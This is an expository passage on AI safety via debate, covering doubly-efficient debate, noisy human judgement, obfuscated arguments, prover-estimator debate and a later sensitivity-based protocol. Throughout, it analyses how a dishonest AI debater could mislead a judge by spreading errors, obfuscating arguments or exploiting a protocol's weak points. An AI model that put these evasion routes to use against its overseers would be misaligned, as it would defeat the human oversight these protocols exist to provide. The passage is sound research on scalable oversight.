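A second protocol uses cross-examination to remove the dependence on *S*. Alice writes out a record of the review, with every question, predicted answer and change to the notes. Bob points to one entry. The judge reads only that entry and the earlier ones it depends on, then asks a person at most one question. The judge's time falls to order *ℓ* log *T*, where *ℓ* is the length of a question to the oracle, while the honest debater's time stays at order *T* log *T*.

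During training, a person answers the judge's question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that once the system is in use, the debate should continue without human involvement, and the user should trust Alice's output unless Bob objects.

### When people's answers are noisy

Two careful lawyers may disagree about a clause, and the same lawyer may answer differently on another day. To allow for this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the oracle answer yes to each question with some probability, independently each time it is asked.

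At every step, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes, and a random draw with that probability decides whether yes or no is recorded. For the draw, a separate copy of each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the protocol keeps the fractional part of their sum. The result is random if either debater is honest. Bob can stop the debate whenever he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then asks people only the question from that step, many times, and compares the share of yes answers with Alice's probability.

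The paper illustrates this with a review of research on whether caffeine helps university students learn. The instructions say to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves one out and says there is a three-quarters probability that a person would see such a flaw in it. Bob objects. If the share of raters who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters, Alice wins.

She could still cheat by shading every probability slightly. Each error would be too small for the judge to detect, but over a long procedure the errors could change the verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use a number *K* that limits how much errors can add up. A procedure is *K*-Lipschitz if, whatever other answers people might have given,

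change in the probability of a yes verdict < *K* × largest change in the probability of a yes to any single question.

Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages and passes only if a person accepts every one. If the chance of accepting each passage falls from 99.9% to 99.8%, the chance that the contract passes falls from about 37% to 14%. A drop of 0.1 percentage points in the first chance lowers the second by 23 points, so *K* is at least 230. By contrast, suppose a claim stands if most of 1,000 studies support it, and a person asked about any one study has a 75% chance of saying that it does. Then a *K* of 4 is enough, because the verdict is safe until the chances fall by nearly 25 points.

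Every procedure of *T* steps satisfies the condition with *K* of order *T*, so the condition excludes no procedure. But the number of human judgements is of order *K*², so the protocol saves human work only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*. For the contract, *K* is 230 and *K*² is over 50,000, so it would take less work to have people judge all 1,000 passages once. The paper's theorem on noisy judgement is therefore a poor fit for its own motivating case, a document in which every passage must be right.

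Chen and colleagues, whose single-machine proofs also need robust computations, suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. If the contract review did this for every passage, small shifts in opinion would rarely change a majority, and *K* would be small. This works only if people clearly lean one way on every passage, because a single clause on which lawyers split evenly would make the verdict fragile again.

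Even when *K* is small, the constant is large. The protocol has the judge collect 192 × (150*K*)² × log 100 answers to the disputed question, which is about 20 million when *K* is 1. A tighter proof could presumably reduce this, but the judge would still have to detect an error of one part in 600 in Alice's probability, which takes tens of thousands of answers under any sampling method if the question is evenly split. The protocol also guarantees the honest debater only a 60% chance of winning, and raising that to 99% takes a majority vote over roughly 130 repetitions. The number of human judgements is constant in the sense that it doesn't grow with *T*, but it is one only when people's answers are fixed rather than noisy.

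| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, fixed answers | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | Constant (at most one) |
| Full record with cross-examination, fixed answers | *T* log *T* | *ℓ* log *T* | Constant (at most one) |
| Full record with cross-examination, noisy answers | *K*²*T* log *T* | *K*² + *ℓ* log *T* | Order *K*² |

The Lipschitz condition resembles the later stability condition of prover-estimator debate. A split of a claim into subclaims is stable with constant *ρ* if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the answer to the main claim changes with probability at most *ρε*. Both conditions limit the error in a conclusion to a fixed multiple of the error in its parts. However, the Lipschitz condition applies to a whole procedure and assumes that the noise in different answers is independent,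 while the stability condition applies to a single split and allows the errors to occur together. A large Lipschitz constant *K* makes judging take much more work, whereas a large *ρ* can stop an honest Alice from winning.

The need to limit how far errors spread arose from treating people as noisy judges, before anyone used such a limit against obfuscated arguments. This is some evidence that stability is a natural requirement for debates about human judgement and that researchers did not add it only to make a proof work.

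Random noise is easier to handle than systematic error. Suppose people always reject ten of the 1,000 passages even though they are sound. A dishonest Bob can search for those ten and point to one. This doesn't count as a failure in the theorem, because the oracle's answers define what is correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead assumes the human may carry out a check incorrectly, so its guarantees depend on how often that happens. In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list biased judgement and obfuscated arguments as future work. Their model lets the debaters consult the oracle itself, so they also ask whether approximately correct predictions of human answers would be enough.

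### The machine-checked proof

The theorem on noisy judgement also has a proof in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of the argument. The code, in *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, differs slightly from the published protocol. For example, it takes random numbers from an outside source instead of from the debaters, and it uses different constants. Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers in doubt to trust the constants in the code.

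The formal proof was written mainly as a way to learn Lean. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step." The formal proof makes a mistake in the reasoning very unlikely, but it does not show whether people behave like the oracle or whether trained systems behave like the honest debater.

### Solutions that the AI has to find

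So far, the debaters have started with a procedure to carry out. In many tasks, though, the AI has to come up with the solution itself, such as a contract that meets a client's needs. A user might ask only whether caffeine improves learning, and leave Alice to propose a research plan, justify each step and carry out the plan.

The protocol needs one extra step for this. Alice first states her solution, with any justification it needs, and the two then debate a procedure for checking it. If the solution is correct, Alice can defend the check. If it is wrong, Bob can carry out the check and find the incorrect step in Alice's record without needing a solution of his own. The resource requirements stay essentially the same, except that *T* is now the length of the check.

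These theorems extend the guarantee to versions of NP and MA in which the checking procedure can query the human-judgement oracle. The solution and the check must both have polynomial length. The honest debater's time limit applies only after the solution is available, so it does not cover the work of finding one, which may be very hard.

The guarantee also applies only when Alice wins. A win shows that a solution exists, but she may lose because she failed to find it. A client can therefore rely on a debate that approves a contract, but cannot conclude from a failed draft that no acceptable contract is possible.

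### Why an error has nowhere to hide

In an obfuscated argument, Bob has to choose between subclaims he cannot evaluate. This never happens in doubly-efficient debate, because every step is either mechanical or a prediction of what a person would say, and the model assumes that Bob can check both.

In the primality example, the full-record protocol would stop Alice from denying whole intervals of factors at once. She would have to write an entry for every candidate factor, which is impossible for a number like RSA-2048. If the agreed procedure is instead the Miller-Rabin test, her record is short, and Bob can rerun the test with the same random numbers and point to the false step.

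This success comes from restricting debates to procedures that both debaters can carry out from beginning to end. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* instead attributes it to "doing away with recursion entirely." That describes the protocol with the full record, but the halving protocol is recursive and equally safe, because Bob can redo the computation in either half.

### The cost of a complete argument

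The same paper calls the requirement to write everything out "a significant sacrifice" and gives an example from software. An AI that proposes a large change to a program would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

The complete argument may also be far longer than the AI's own reasoning. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* responds to the objection that some AI reasoning has no version that people can check. It argues that human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, and that on a widely held view, any computation can imitate another with at most a polynomial increase in time. But squaring is a polynomial increase, so if an AI needs a million steps, the human-checkable version could need 10¹², and the honest debater would have to get through all of them. For a rule of thumb learned from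 training data, the human-checkable justification may be about as long as the data. A guarantee that the honest debater needs only about *T* log *T* steps is of little use if *T*, the length of the complete argument, is that large.

Recursion seems the obvious way to avoid this work. Suppose the AI's reasoning has 1,000 steps, and each can be expanded into 1,000 steps that a person could judge. The complete argument would have a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice would write out her 1,000 steps, Bob would dispute one, and Alice would expand only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps.

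However, if Alice's first 1,000 steps form an obfuscated argument, Bob may have to expand them all to find the false one, which removes the saving. So Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid obfuscation by giving up the feature of debate that was supposed to make very long arguments manageable.

Li and colleagues describe the computation needed to debate a tree of subclaims. If each claim splits into *q* subclaims, and it takes *d* successive splits to reach claims a person can judge, the tree ends in *q*^*d* claims. Doubly-efficient debate lets a person judge just one of them, but the debaters still need time of order *q*^*d*, which Li and colleagues call infeasible in most cases. With ten subclaims per split and ten splits, the tree ends in ten billion claims.

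### How much coverage the restriction removed

The 2018 theorem covered all of PSPACE, but the 2023 theorems cover only questions that have a polynomial-length argument people could, in principle, check step by step.

This reduction in coverage comes from requiring the honest debater to find the error in polynomial time, not from asking people so few questions. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of a debate the judge has to read when the debaters have unlimited computing power. It finds that, for a question of length *n*, reading a number of bits proportional to log *n* is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. A judge who reads very little can therefore cover all of PSPACE if the debaters are strong enough.

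The 2023 result gives up nothing that computationally limited debaters could already do. Barnes and Christiano had offered the complexity class MA only as an analogy for the questions on which people could trust such debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved the positive half of that analogy, extended it to questions that depend on human judgement, and calculated how many judgements are needed. The reader who proposed written arguments in 2020 had no proof that an honest debater would win, or that one disputed passage would be enough.

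The result therefore gives debate more support on a smaller set of questions. For the arguments it covers, it replaces an honest debater that nobody can build with one that does an amount of work comparable to that needed to solve the problem. It does not cover arguments too long to write out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues end by asking whether there is an intermediate model in which the honest debater always has an efficient strategy but nobody has to produce the whole human-checkable argument.

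## Stable arguments and prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes an intermediate model of this kind. Alice, the prover, still splits claims into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, now only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than which one is false. Alice then has to show where his probabilities are wrong. An error that neither debater can locate now hurts Alice, who made the argument, instead of Bob.

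The first preprint, released in June 2025, had an error in its main theorem. A corrected version, released in July 2026, changed the definition of the arguments that the protocol can accept.

### One round of the game

Suppose Alice claims that most of five studies support some conclusion. Four of them do, so her claim is true. Bob dishonestly gives it a probability of only 20%. The round then runs as follows:

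1. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. Here she says that 20% is too low.
2. She splits the claim into five subclaims, one for each study. A rule that both debaters know in advance, in this case a majority vote, turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the main claim.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
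4. The protocol randomly draws a yes or no for each subclaim according to Bob's probabilities, and applies the rule. On average, this gives the probability that Bob's new figures imply for the main claim. Alice gains if it is above 20% and loses if it is below, in proportion to the difference. Whatever she gains, Bob loses.
5. Alice picks the subclaim where Bob's probability is furthest from the truth. It becomes the main claim of the next round, which is played for a larger reward.

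In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and that judgement replaces the random draw. Each debate therefore needs only one human judgement.

Bob could admit the truth in step 3 and give the four supporting studies high probabilities. But these would imply that the main claim is almost certain, and Alice would gain the difference between that and his 20%. To stay consistent with 20%, his probabilities must have the majority fail 80% of the time. Each failure requires at least two of the four supporting studies to come out as "no", so his errors on those four must add up to at least 160 percentage points, which means he is wrong by at least 40 points about one of them. Alice picks that study and says his probability is too low, and a person confirms it.

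Bob's error has shrunk from 80 percentage points to 40, so the rewards have to grow. Suppose an error of 100 percentage points is worth 1 point in the first round and 3 in the second. If Bob admits the truth at once, Alice gains 0.8. If he stays consistent, she gains nothing in the first round and at least 1.2 in the second. He can make her lose 0.2 in the first round by giving figures that imply 0%, but then he must be wrong by at least 50 percentage points about some study, and she gains at least 1.5 in the second.

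When Bob is honest, Alice has no errors to point out, so she needs another reason to be honest herself. The protocol therefore offers her a small reward, *w*, before the first round. It draws a yes or no at random, using Bob's probability for the original question, and gives Alice *w* if the draw matches her answer. If Bob is confident and right, she earns *w* by answering truthfully.

### How far errors spread

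In the example, Bob's error could only halve from one round to the next because the majority vote doesn't depend much on any one study. The stability constant *ρ* measures this dependence. The error in a claim is at most *ρ* times *ε*, the largest error probability among its subclaims. The subclaims' errors may occur together, so *ρ* has to be large enough for this bound to hold in the worst arrangement.

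One can compute *ρ* from the expected number of wrong answers. Suppose 66 of 99 studies support a conclusion, a two-thirds majority. The majority fails only if at least 17 of those 66 answers are wrong, which leaves 49. If each answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the expected number of wrong answers among the 66 is at most 66*ε*. Since a failure requires at least 17 wrong answers, its probability is at most (66/17)*ε*, or about 3.9*ε*. For a two-thirds majority, the constant approaches 4 as the number of studies grows.

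If only 50 of the 99 studies support the conclusion, one wrong answer can overturn the majority. The budget is 50*ε* and each failure uses 1, so *ρ* is 50. Li and colleagues use the same two cases to explain why an argument is suspect if it depends on every piece of uncertain evidence.

A conjunction is a claim that holds only if all of its subclaims hold. If a conjunction of *q* subclaims is true, a single error makes it fail, and the errors can be arranged so that no two occur together. The constant *ρ* then equals *q*, its largest possible value.

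| How the subclaims settle the claim | Errors needed to change the answer | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 5, with 4 true | 2 of 4 | 2 |
| Majority of 99, with 66 true | 17 of 66 | About 4 |
| Majority of 99, with 50 true | 1 of 50 | 50 |
| All *q* must be true | 1 of *q* | *q* |
| Both halves of a computation must be right | 1 of 2 | 2 |

The constant in the last row applies to every split, so after *d* splits Bob can spread an error in the original claim until each subclaim contains only 1/*ρ*^*d* of it. A computation of *T* steps takes log₂ *T* halvings to reach a single step, so *ρ*^*d* = *T* when *ρ* = 2. If a contract has 1,024 passages, ten halvings give *ρ*^*d* = 1,024. Bob can reject a sound contract by claiming that exactly one passage is bad and that each is equally likely to be the bad one. He is then wrong about each passage by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and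 the debate takes no less work than checking every passage.

The saving can be large when claims are decided by majority. With 99 studies per split and three levels of splits, the full tree ends in 970,299 claims, while *ρ*^*d* is about 64 if every split has a two-thirds majority.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates a stable argument with software. Alice, an AI, proposes a large change to a program and supplies many tests of it. Bob may doubt that any one test shows the code is correct, but the tests together can still make it likely that the code is correct. If Alice has instead written code with bugs that neither debater can find, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she cannot reliably say which are too low.

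### What Alice has to know

An honest argument must meet two conditions, stability and provability. The theorem is stated for a set of strategies that Alice could play, such as all networks of a given size. An argument is provable if a single strategy in that set correctly answers every subclaim the argument uses.

A model that is right to rely on a rule of thumb, but has discarded the training details behind it, fails this condition.

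Without provability, stability would be too easy to obtain. In the comments on his and Brown-Cohen's post about the protocol, Irving explained that one could rewrite a problem as an algebraic expression over a finite number system. The problem would then always have plenty of independent evidence, which could make the argument stable, but Alice might be unable to compute any of it.

The protocol also checks that Alice sticks to one version of the facts. In the last round, a fresh copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the part of the underlying proof that the person will judge, so she can't adapt it to what Bob has said. Cross-examination similarly stopped debaters from changing the meaning of "the iceberg".

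Whether the correct answer to a question is yes or no, it must have a proof that someone could check in polynomial time with access to human judgement. In terms of complexity classes, this is no broader than doubly-efficient debate, which already covers the version of NP with human judgement. The advantage is that nobody has to write out the whole proof, and Alice only has to answer questions about the parts that come up.

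### The main theorem and the two halves of its proof

Theorem 6.1 has a completeness half and a soundness half, both stated in terms of Alice's expected reward.

The completeness result assumes that Alice's argument is stable and provable on all but a small share of questions. She then has an honest strategy that earns her at least (1 − *ε*)*w* on nearly all questions, regardless of Bob's strategy or computing power.

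The proof follows Bob's error down the tree, as in the example with five studies. If he is right about the original question to within *ε*, Alice collects the opening reward almost every time. If he is wrong by more, in every round his new figures either contradict his old ones, which earns Alice a reward immediately, or contain an error about some subclaim. Stability limits how much smaller this error can be than his error about the claim above it. Provability lets Alice recognise the subclaim with the largest error. The rewards grow fast enough that catching Bob later earns Alice more than she has lost by then. If she has not caught him before the last round, the person's answer exposes his error there.

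The soundness half says that for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a reply of limited size that holds her average reward to at most

*w* × (the share of questions she answers correctly) + *η*.

Bob can make the error term *η* smaller by using more computing power, even if Alice's argument is unstable and full of subclaims that nobody can evaluate.

In the primality example, Alice defends her false claim that *x* is prime by saying that none of ten intervals contains a factor. Bob gives the original claim a probability of 0%. He then says that exactly one interval contains a factor and that each has a 90% chance of containing none. These probabilities are consistent with his 0%, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. She picks an interval and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten she is right and gains a tenth of the reward at stake, and one time in ten she is wrong and loses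 nine tenths of it. Her average gain is zero, as it would be if she said that 90% is too high. To do better, she would have to know something about where the factor is.

To generalise this, the proof has to find probabilities for Bob that Alice cannot tell from the truth on average. They can be wrong about individual subclaims, but any method Alice could use to pick a subclaim and a direction must earn her almost nothing when averaged over questions. The proof builds these probabilities in steps. Bob starts by treating all 2^*q* combinations of answers to the *q* subclaims as equally likely. If Alice could use some method to earn more than a small amount *δ* on average, his probabilities shift to reduce the error that the method exploits. This kind of repeated correction is called online gradient descent, and a standard result shows that it must stop after a number of corrections of order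 2^*q*/*δ*², when no method Alice could use earns her more than *δ* on average.

Only the completeness half assumes stability. An honest Alice can lose with a correct but unstable argument, although a liar can't gain by making an unstable one. In the contract review, her only complaint about Bob's reply is that his probability for each passage is too low by less than a tenth of a percentage point. When rewards are set for arguments of ordinary stability, she gains less from that complaint than she loses from Bob's rejection of the original claim, so the protocol rejects her correct argument. The same reply from Bob protects the judge when Alice's argument contains an error that nobody can find.

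### An average guarantee, with Alice moving first

Theorem 6.2 uses these two bounds to derive a result about how the debaters would play. It considers a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and the other debater responds as well as possible. If nearly all questions have stable and provable arguments, then in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, Alice answers less than a 4*ε* fraction of the questions wrongly.

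The proof compares Alice's rewards from lying and from honesty. If she lied on a share *γ* of questions, Bob's best response would limit her reward to about (1 − *γ*)*w*. The honest strategy would give her about (1 − *ε*)*w*, so she would switch to it unless *γ* were roughly as small as *ε*. The other error terms account for the factor of 4. With *ε* at 10%, the theorem would allow wrong answers on up to 40% of questions, so a useful guarantee needs a much smaller *ε*, which requires a larger Bob.

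Alice has to move first because of how the proof finds Bob's reply. Her honest strategy works against any opponent, so she can commit to it in advance. Bob's probabilities only withstand the methods available to one particular Alice, so he may need new probabilities if she changes her strategy. Training would have to give Bob time to adjust after each change.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a small language model in both roles, updating Bob five times as often as Alice. They did not get the honest behaviour that the theorem predicts. But they rewarded Bob for accurate probabilities on every subclaim instead of using the protocol's own rewards, so their result is weak evidence about the protocol.

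The guarantee is also an average over questions. Suppose that neither debater can distinguish between 100 questions, and that the answer is yes for 90 of them. If Bob says 90% every time, Alice can't exploit his errors, although he favours the wrong answer on ten of the questions. A user who looks at a single debate can't be sure that its question isn't one of the ten. The average guarantee is weaker than that of doubly-efficient debate, where an honest debater wins on each question with at least a stated probability. The paper suggested that an average guarantee was the best one could expect, but Li and colleagues have since found a protocol that works on each question for the same class of stable problems.

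An average is enough for some purposes. Training repeats rewards many times, so a reward that favours honesty on average still encourages it. Alice's average reward is also a test of whether training has succeeded. Since *w* is known in advance, an average well below it shows that she is often wrong or that her arguments don't meet the two conditions. A high average is reassuring only if Bob is playing close to his best response, because a dishonest Alice would also earn high rewards against a weak Bob.

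### Does Bob need only "comparable" computing power?

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* claims that an honest Bob can win with effort "comparable to their dishonest opponent." This matters because the problem with obfuscation was that an honest debater needed more effort than a dishonest one.

The theorem measures Bob's effort relative to Alice's. It models Bob as a circuit, a fixed network of simple operations, each of which may query Alice's strategy. If the number of subclaims per split stays fixed, the number of operations is polynomial in the length of the question. Complexity theorists consider this overhead modest, and it does not depend on how hard Alice's subclaims are to evaluate.

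The bound on Bob's size is large even for a small debate. For example, *q* = 5 subclaims per split and *ρ* = 2 fit a majority vote in which four of five subclaims are true. With three splits and an error parameter of 10%, the bound is about 4 × 10¹⁰ times *n*, the length of the question, ignoring constants. For a question of 1,000 bits, that is 40 trillion operations. The full tree of this debate ends in 125 claims, so Bob could expand all of it with a tiny fraction of those operations.

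This is only an upper bound on what Bob would need. The proof has to work against every Alice, so it doesn't use any pattern in her subclaims. It also lists a separate probability for every combination of answers, which accounts for a factor of 2^(2*q). Going from five subclaims per split to ten multiplies that factor by 1,024, and with 99 studies it is about 4 × 10⁵⁹. A real Bob could judge 99 studies without such a list by giving each study a probability and making a simple assumption about how the studies' errors are related, but the theorem does not show that this would be good enough.

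The bound is therefore least useful where stability should help most. A claim supported by many pieces of evidence can have a small *ρ* and a very large tree, but the theorem requires each split to produce only a few subclaims.

Making the debate longer doesn't quickly fix this. Later rounds must be worth at least *ρ* times as much as earlier ones, so if the total reward is capped, *w* shrinks by at least that factor with each additional split. Bob's average error must stay well below *w*, and his size grows with the inverse square of that error. In the example with five subclaims, each additional split multiplies the size of the tree by 5 and the bound on Bob's size by at least 4, so the bound shrinks relative to the tree by at most a fifth per split, and may not shrink at all.

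The proof also does not show how to obtain this Bob. Each correction to his probabilities requires comparing them with the true answers, which in general take exponential time to compute. The paper says the procedure "cannot be run". The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, and the number of corrections limits how large he has to be. Developers would have to hope that training on the rewards from actual debates produces this Bob or another who does as well.

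"Comparable" is therefore justified as a description of how Bob's size scales when each split is small. This scaling doesn't show that two copies of the same AI system, with the same time to think, would be evenly matched.

Even the theoretical claim needs Bob to have access to what Alice knows, which the theorem provides by letting him call her strategy at every step. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where a flaw is and Bob does not, Irving replied that the setting assumes two debaters with the same heuristics, such as two copies of one model. Irving did not expect Alice to be able to hide a flaw from Bob if the two are similar and Bob can see her thoughts or her context. But if Alice is a stronger or very different model, he expected her to find arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

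### The error in the first version

The main theorem was wrong as stated for the first version of the protocol. That version let Bob's probability for each subclaim depend on the answers already drawn for earlier subclaims. It defined stability using these conditional probabilities, and the one Bob gave for the chosen subclaim carried over to the next round.

An obfuscated argument can earn Alice a reward for defending a false claim. Suppose she supports the claim with two subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and nobody knows which. Bob rightly gives the main claim 0% and gives the first subclaim 50%. If the draw for the first comes out true, he has to give the second 0%, because if both were true, the main claim would be too. But the second has a 50% chance of being true. Alice picks it, says that 0% is too low, and gains half the reward on average.

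Bob could give the second subclaim a probability of 50% regardless of the first draw. Both draws are then true a quarter of the time, which contradicts the 0% he gave the main claim, and Alice collects a quarter of that round's reward. In both cases she profits from an argument whose error she can't locate, which the protocol was supposed to prevent.

The corrected version defines stability in terms of each subclaim's overall probability. In the example, Bob can correctly say that each subclaim has a 50% chance of being true and that exactly one of them is, and Alice can't gain an advantage from either statement.

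This repair makes the condition on honest arguments more demanding. The old definition limited Bob's error on each subclaim to *ε* whatever the earlier answers were, so his errors could not be arranged to occur together. Suppose five subclaims are true, a majority decides, and *ε* is 1%. Under the old definition, three or more answers are wrong in about one in 100,000 debates. Under the new one, the errors can be arranged to occur three at a time, so the majority is wrong in up to 1.7% of debates. The old definition also allowed the constant to be below 1, so that errors shrank on their way up the tree. Under the new one, the constant is at least 1 for any split in which errors can change the answer.

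The first version also contained a theorem showing that stable arguments exist. If each human judgement in a proof has enough independent pieces of evidence behind it, Alice can replace that judgement with a majority vote over the evidence. John von Neumann used a similar method in 1956 to design reliable circuits from unreliable parts. The theorem showed that enough votes would make any checkable argument stable, as long as the evidence was available and independent. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* warned that the protocol had no way to check whether the evidence was independent.

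The corrected version does not contain this theorem, and a calculation shows why the method no longer works. Suppose a claim has ten conditions that must all hold. With one judgement for each, *ρ* is 10. If each judgement is replaced with a majority vote over five pieces of evidence, all of which support it, 50 answers can be wrong and three errors in the same vote make the claim fail, so *ρ* is 50/3, or about 17. The additional evidence makes the argument less stable because the definition allows for the worst case, in which Bob's errors fall in the same vote. Under the old definition, with *ε* at 1%, the same votes would have reduced the chance of failure to about one in 10,000.

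Alice can still satisfy the definition of stability with a majority vote, because a claim that follows from a clear majority of its evidence has a small *ρ* even if the errors are related. But the majority rule has to be valid for the claim, and it may not be if all the studies rely on the same faulty data. There is also no longer a general method for turning a fragile proof into a stable one, so whether a stable argument exists depends on the question. How often one exists is an empirical matter.

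### What Barnes thought the protocol left unsolved

Barnes, whose experiments first revealed obfuscated arguments, responded to Brown-Cohen and Irving's post in 2025. She was impressed that they had found a formal setting where something meaningful could be proved. But she did not think the result should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that split questions into parts, and she found the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving agreed with her comment.

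Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, asked why it should change so little. He suggested that Barnes might already have known that obfuscation only threatens completeness, in which case the result would still be significant news to most people who had thought about the problem. Or she might think Bob's refutation is too inefficient, so that proving a small circuit exists has little practical relevance.

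Barnes replied that the protocol does not solve the examples in the original post, which asked for a way to distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones of the same form. In the example with intervals of factors, if *x* really is prime, Alice knows from the Miller-Rabin test that no interval contains a factor, so she can answer every subclaim and her argument is provable. But the argument is a conjunction, so *ρ* equals the number of intervals, and Bob can reply as he would to the lie. The protocol therefore prevents Alice from winning with this argument whether or not *x* is prime. She could still choose a different argument, such as one based on the primality test itself, if she has one that is short or stable enough.

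Barnes is right on this point, and the paper doesn't claim otherwise, since it makes stability a condition for completeness. Pfau's first suggestion also has some merit. A judge could always have avoided being fooled by rejecting every long argument. Prover-estimator debate improves on that by also accepting stable long arguments, and nobody had proved this about any earlier protocol for debaters with limited computing power. Pfau's second suggestion remains a fair concern given the size of the bound on Bob.

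Another commenter asked for examples of claims that might have no stable argument. Barnes answered that the definition seemed strong, because it required the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. This would exclude any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof in which every step has to be right. That was true of the first version, but the corrected version allows *ρ* to be above 1. It therefore no longer excludes a conjunction of three subclaims, though each one Alice uses triples the possible error. Barnes had also said that stability trades off against an argument's length, and that the speed at which exploring the tree produces evidence about which debater is dishonest is what matters. The quantity *ρ*^*d* roughly measures this, and for a long proof made only of conjunctions it is as large as the proof.

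Barnes saw two ways debate might still succeed. One is that obfuscated arguments turn out to be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters usually have a compact, stable argument available. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But she also thought exceptions were easy to find, and mentioned Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate a language without any translated examples.

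The other is a protocol that accounts for how the debaters know what they know. Some long arguments follow the structure of the debaters' understanding, so they could quickly locate any flaw. A mathematician may know at once whether a proposed lemma is true, although the full proof is long and every step matters. Barnes wanted a protocol that would accept such arguments and reject those in which nobody would know where to look for a flaw. Prover-estimator debate does not make this distinction, because its stability condition depends on how the subclaims combine, not on how easily the debaters could find a false one.

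## Whether the stability condition can be avoided

Prover-estimator debate rejects a correct argument if one wrong subclaim could overturn it, even when Alice can answer every subclaim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* left open whether a better protocol could accept such arguments. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, listed as an open problem removing one of the factors in the bound on Bob's size, which include stability, or proving that the bound is tight.

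In October 2026, Li and colleagues answered much of this. They found a protocol that makes Bob's task far easier on the same stable problems. They also proved that no protocol can avoid the extra work that comes from *ρ* if the debaters and the judge can only put questions to human judgement and cannot examine how it reaches its answers.

### Bob's new task

In the new protocol, Alice commits to an answer for every subclaim, and Bob no longer gives probabilities. Everyone agrees in advance on a limit for *ρ*. One run goes as follows:

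1. Alice answers the main question.
2. She splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one yes or no. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, must turn these answers into her answer to the claim. Otherwise she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above the limit, she loses.
4. If it is within the limit, Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the result. Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.
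5. After the last split, a person answers the remaining subclaim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

Bob only has to understand how the subclaims combine, without deciding whether any of them is true. In the primality example, Alice says that none of ten intervals contains a factor, and all ten answers have to be right. That gives a sensitivity of 10, so with a limit of 4 she loses at the first split, whether or not the number is prime.

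### Fractional block sensitivity

A sensitive block is a set of answers to subclaims that would change the result if all of them were reversed together. Each sensitive block gets a weight of zero or more, and the blocks containing the answer to any one subclaim can have a combined weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible under these limits.

In the earlier example where 66 of 99 studies support a conclusion, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block. The total weight is largest when all these blocks have the same weight. Each of the 66 studies is in 17/66 of the blocks, so the total weight can reach 66/17, or about 3.9.

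*ρ* also has this value for that majority, and the two quantities are always equal when Alice's answers are correct. In prover-estimator debate, a dishonest Bob spreads his error over sensitive blocks, and the limit on his error about each subclaim works like the limit on the weight at each subclaim.

Finding the largest total weight is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that has a companion problem, called its dual, with the same optimal value. In the dual, each subclaim gets a weight, and the goal is to minimise the total while giving every sensitive block a combined weight of at least 1. For the 66 supporting studies, the solution is a weight of 1/17 each, because the weights of any 17 studies then add up to 1.

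Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its dual weight. Here he picks one of the 66 supporting studies at random. He ignores the other 33, because Alice gains nothing by denying that a study supports her conclusion.

The weights need not be equal. Suppose a claim holds only if a shared dataset is genuine and at least 50 of 98 studies support the conclusion. Alice says that the dataset is genuine and that 66 studies agree. The dataset gets a weight of 1, and each supporting study gets 1/17 because 17 of them would have to be wrong to bring the count below 50. The weights total about 4.9, so Bob asks about the dataset roughly one time in five. Chen and colleagues use a stricter condition in their single-machine proofs, which requires the result to stay the same even if a certain share of the answers are wrong. By that standard the argument is fragile, because one wrong answer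 in 99 can overturn it.

A conjunction is fragile only when Alice says it holds. If she says a contract fails because one passage is bad, only reversing her answer about that passage would change the result. The sensitivity is 1, and Bob always asks about that passage. The protocol is therefore efficient at rejecting bad contracts but not at approving good ones.

### How often Bob catches a false answer

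Suppose Alice's answer to the main claim is wrong. Her answers to the subclaims lead to this wrong result, and the correct answers would lead to the right one, so correcting the ones she got wrong would change the result. Those wrong answers therefore form a sensitive block, and their dual weights add up to at least 1. All the dual weights add up to at most *ρ*, because she passed the sensitivity check. Bob therefore picks one of her wrong answers with probability at least 1/*ρ*.

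In the next round, Alice must defend that wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies however she splits it. After *d* splits, there is a probability of at least 1/*ρ*^*d* that she has lost or that a person is about to contradict her. An honest Alice with a stable argument passes every check and agrees with the person at the end, so she wins every run, and a single loss is therefore enough to reject an answer.

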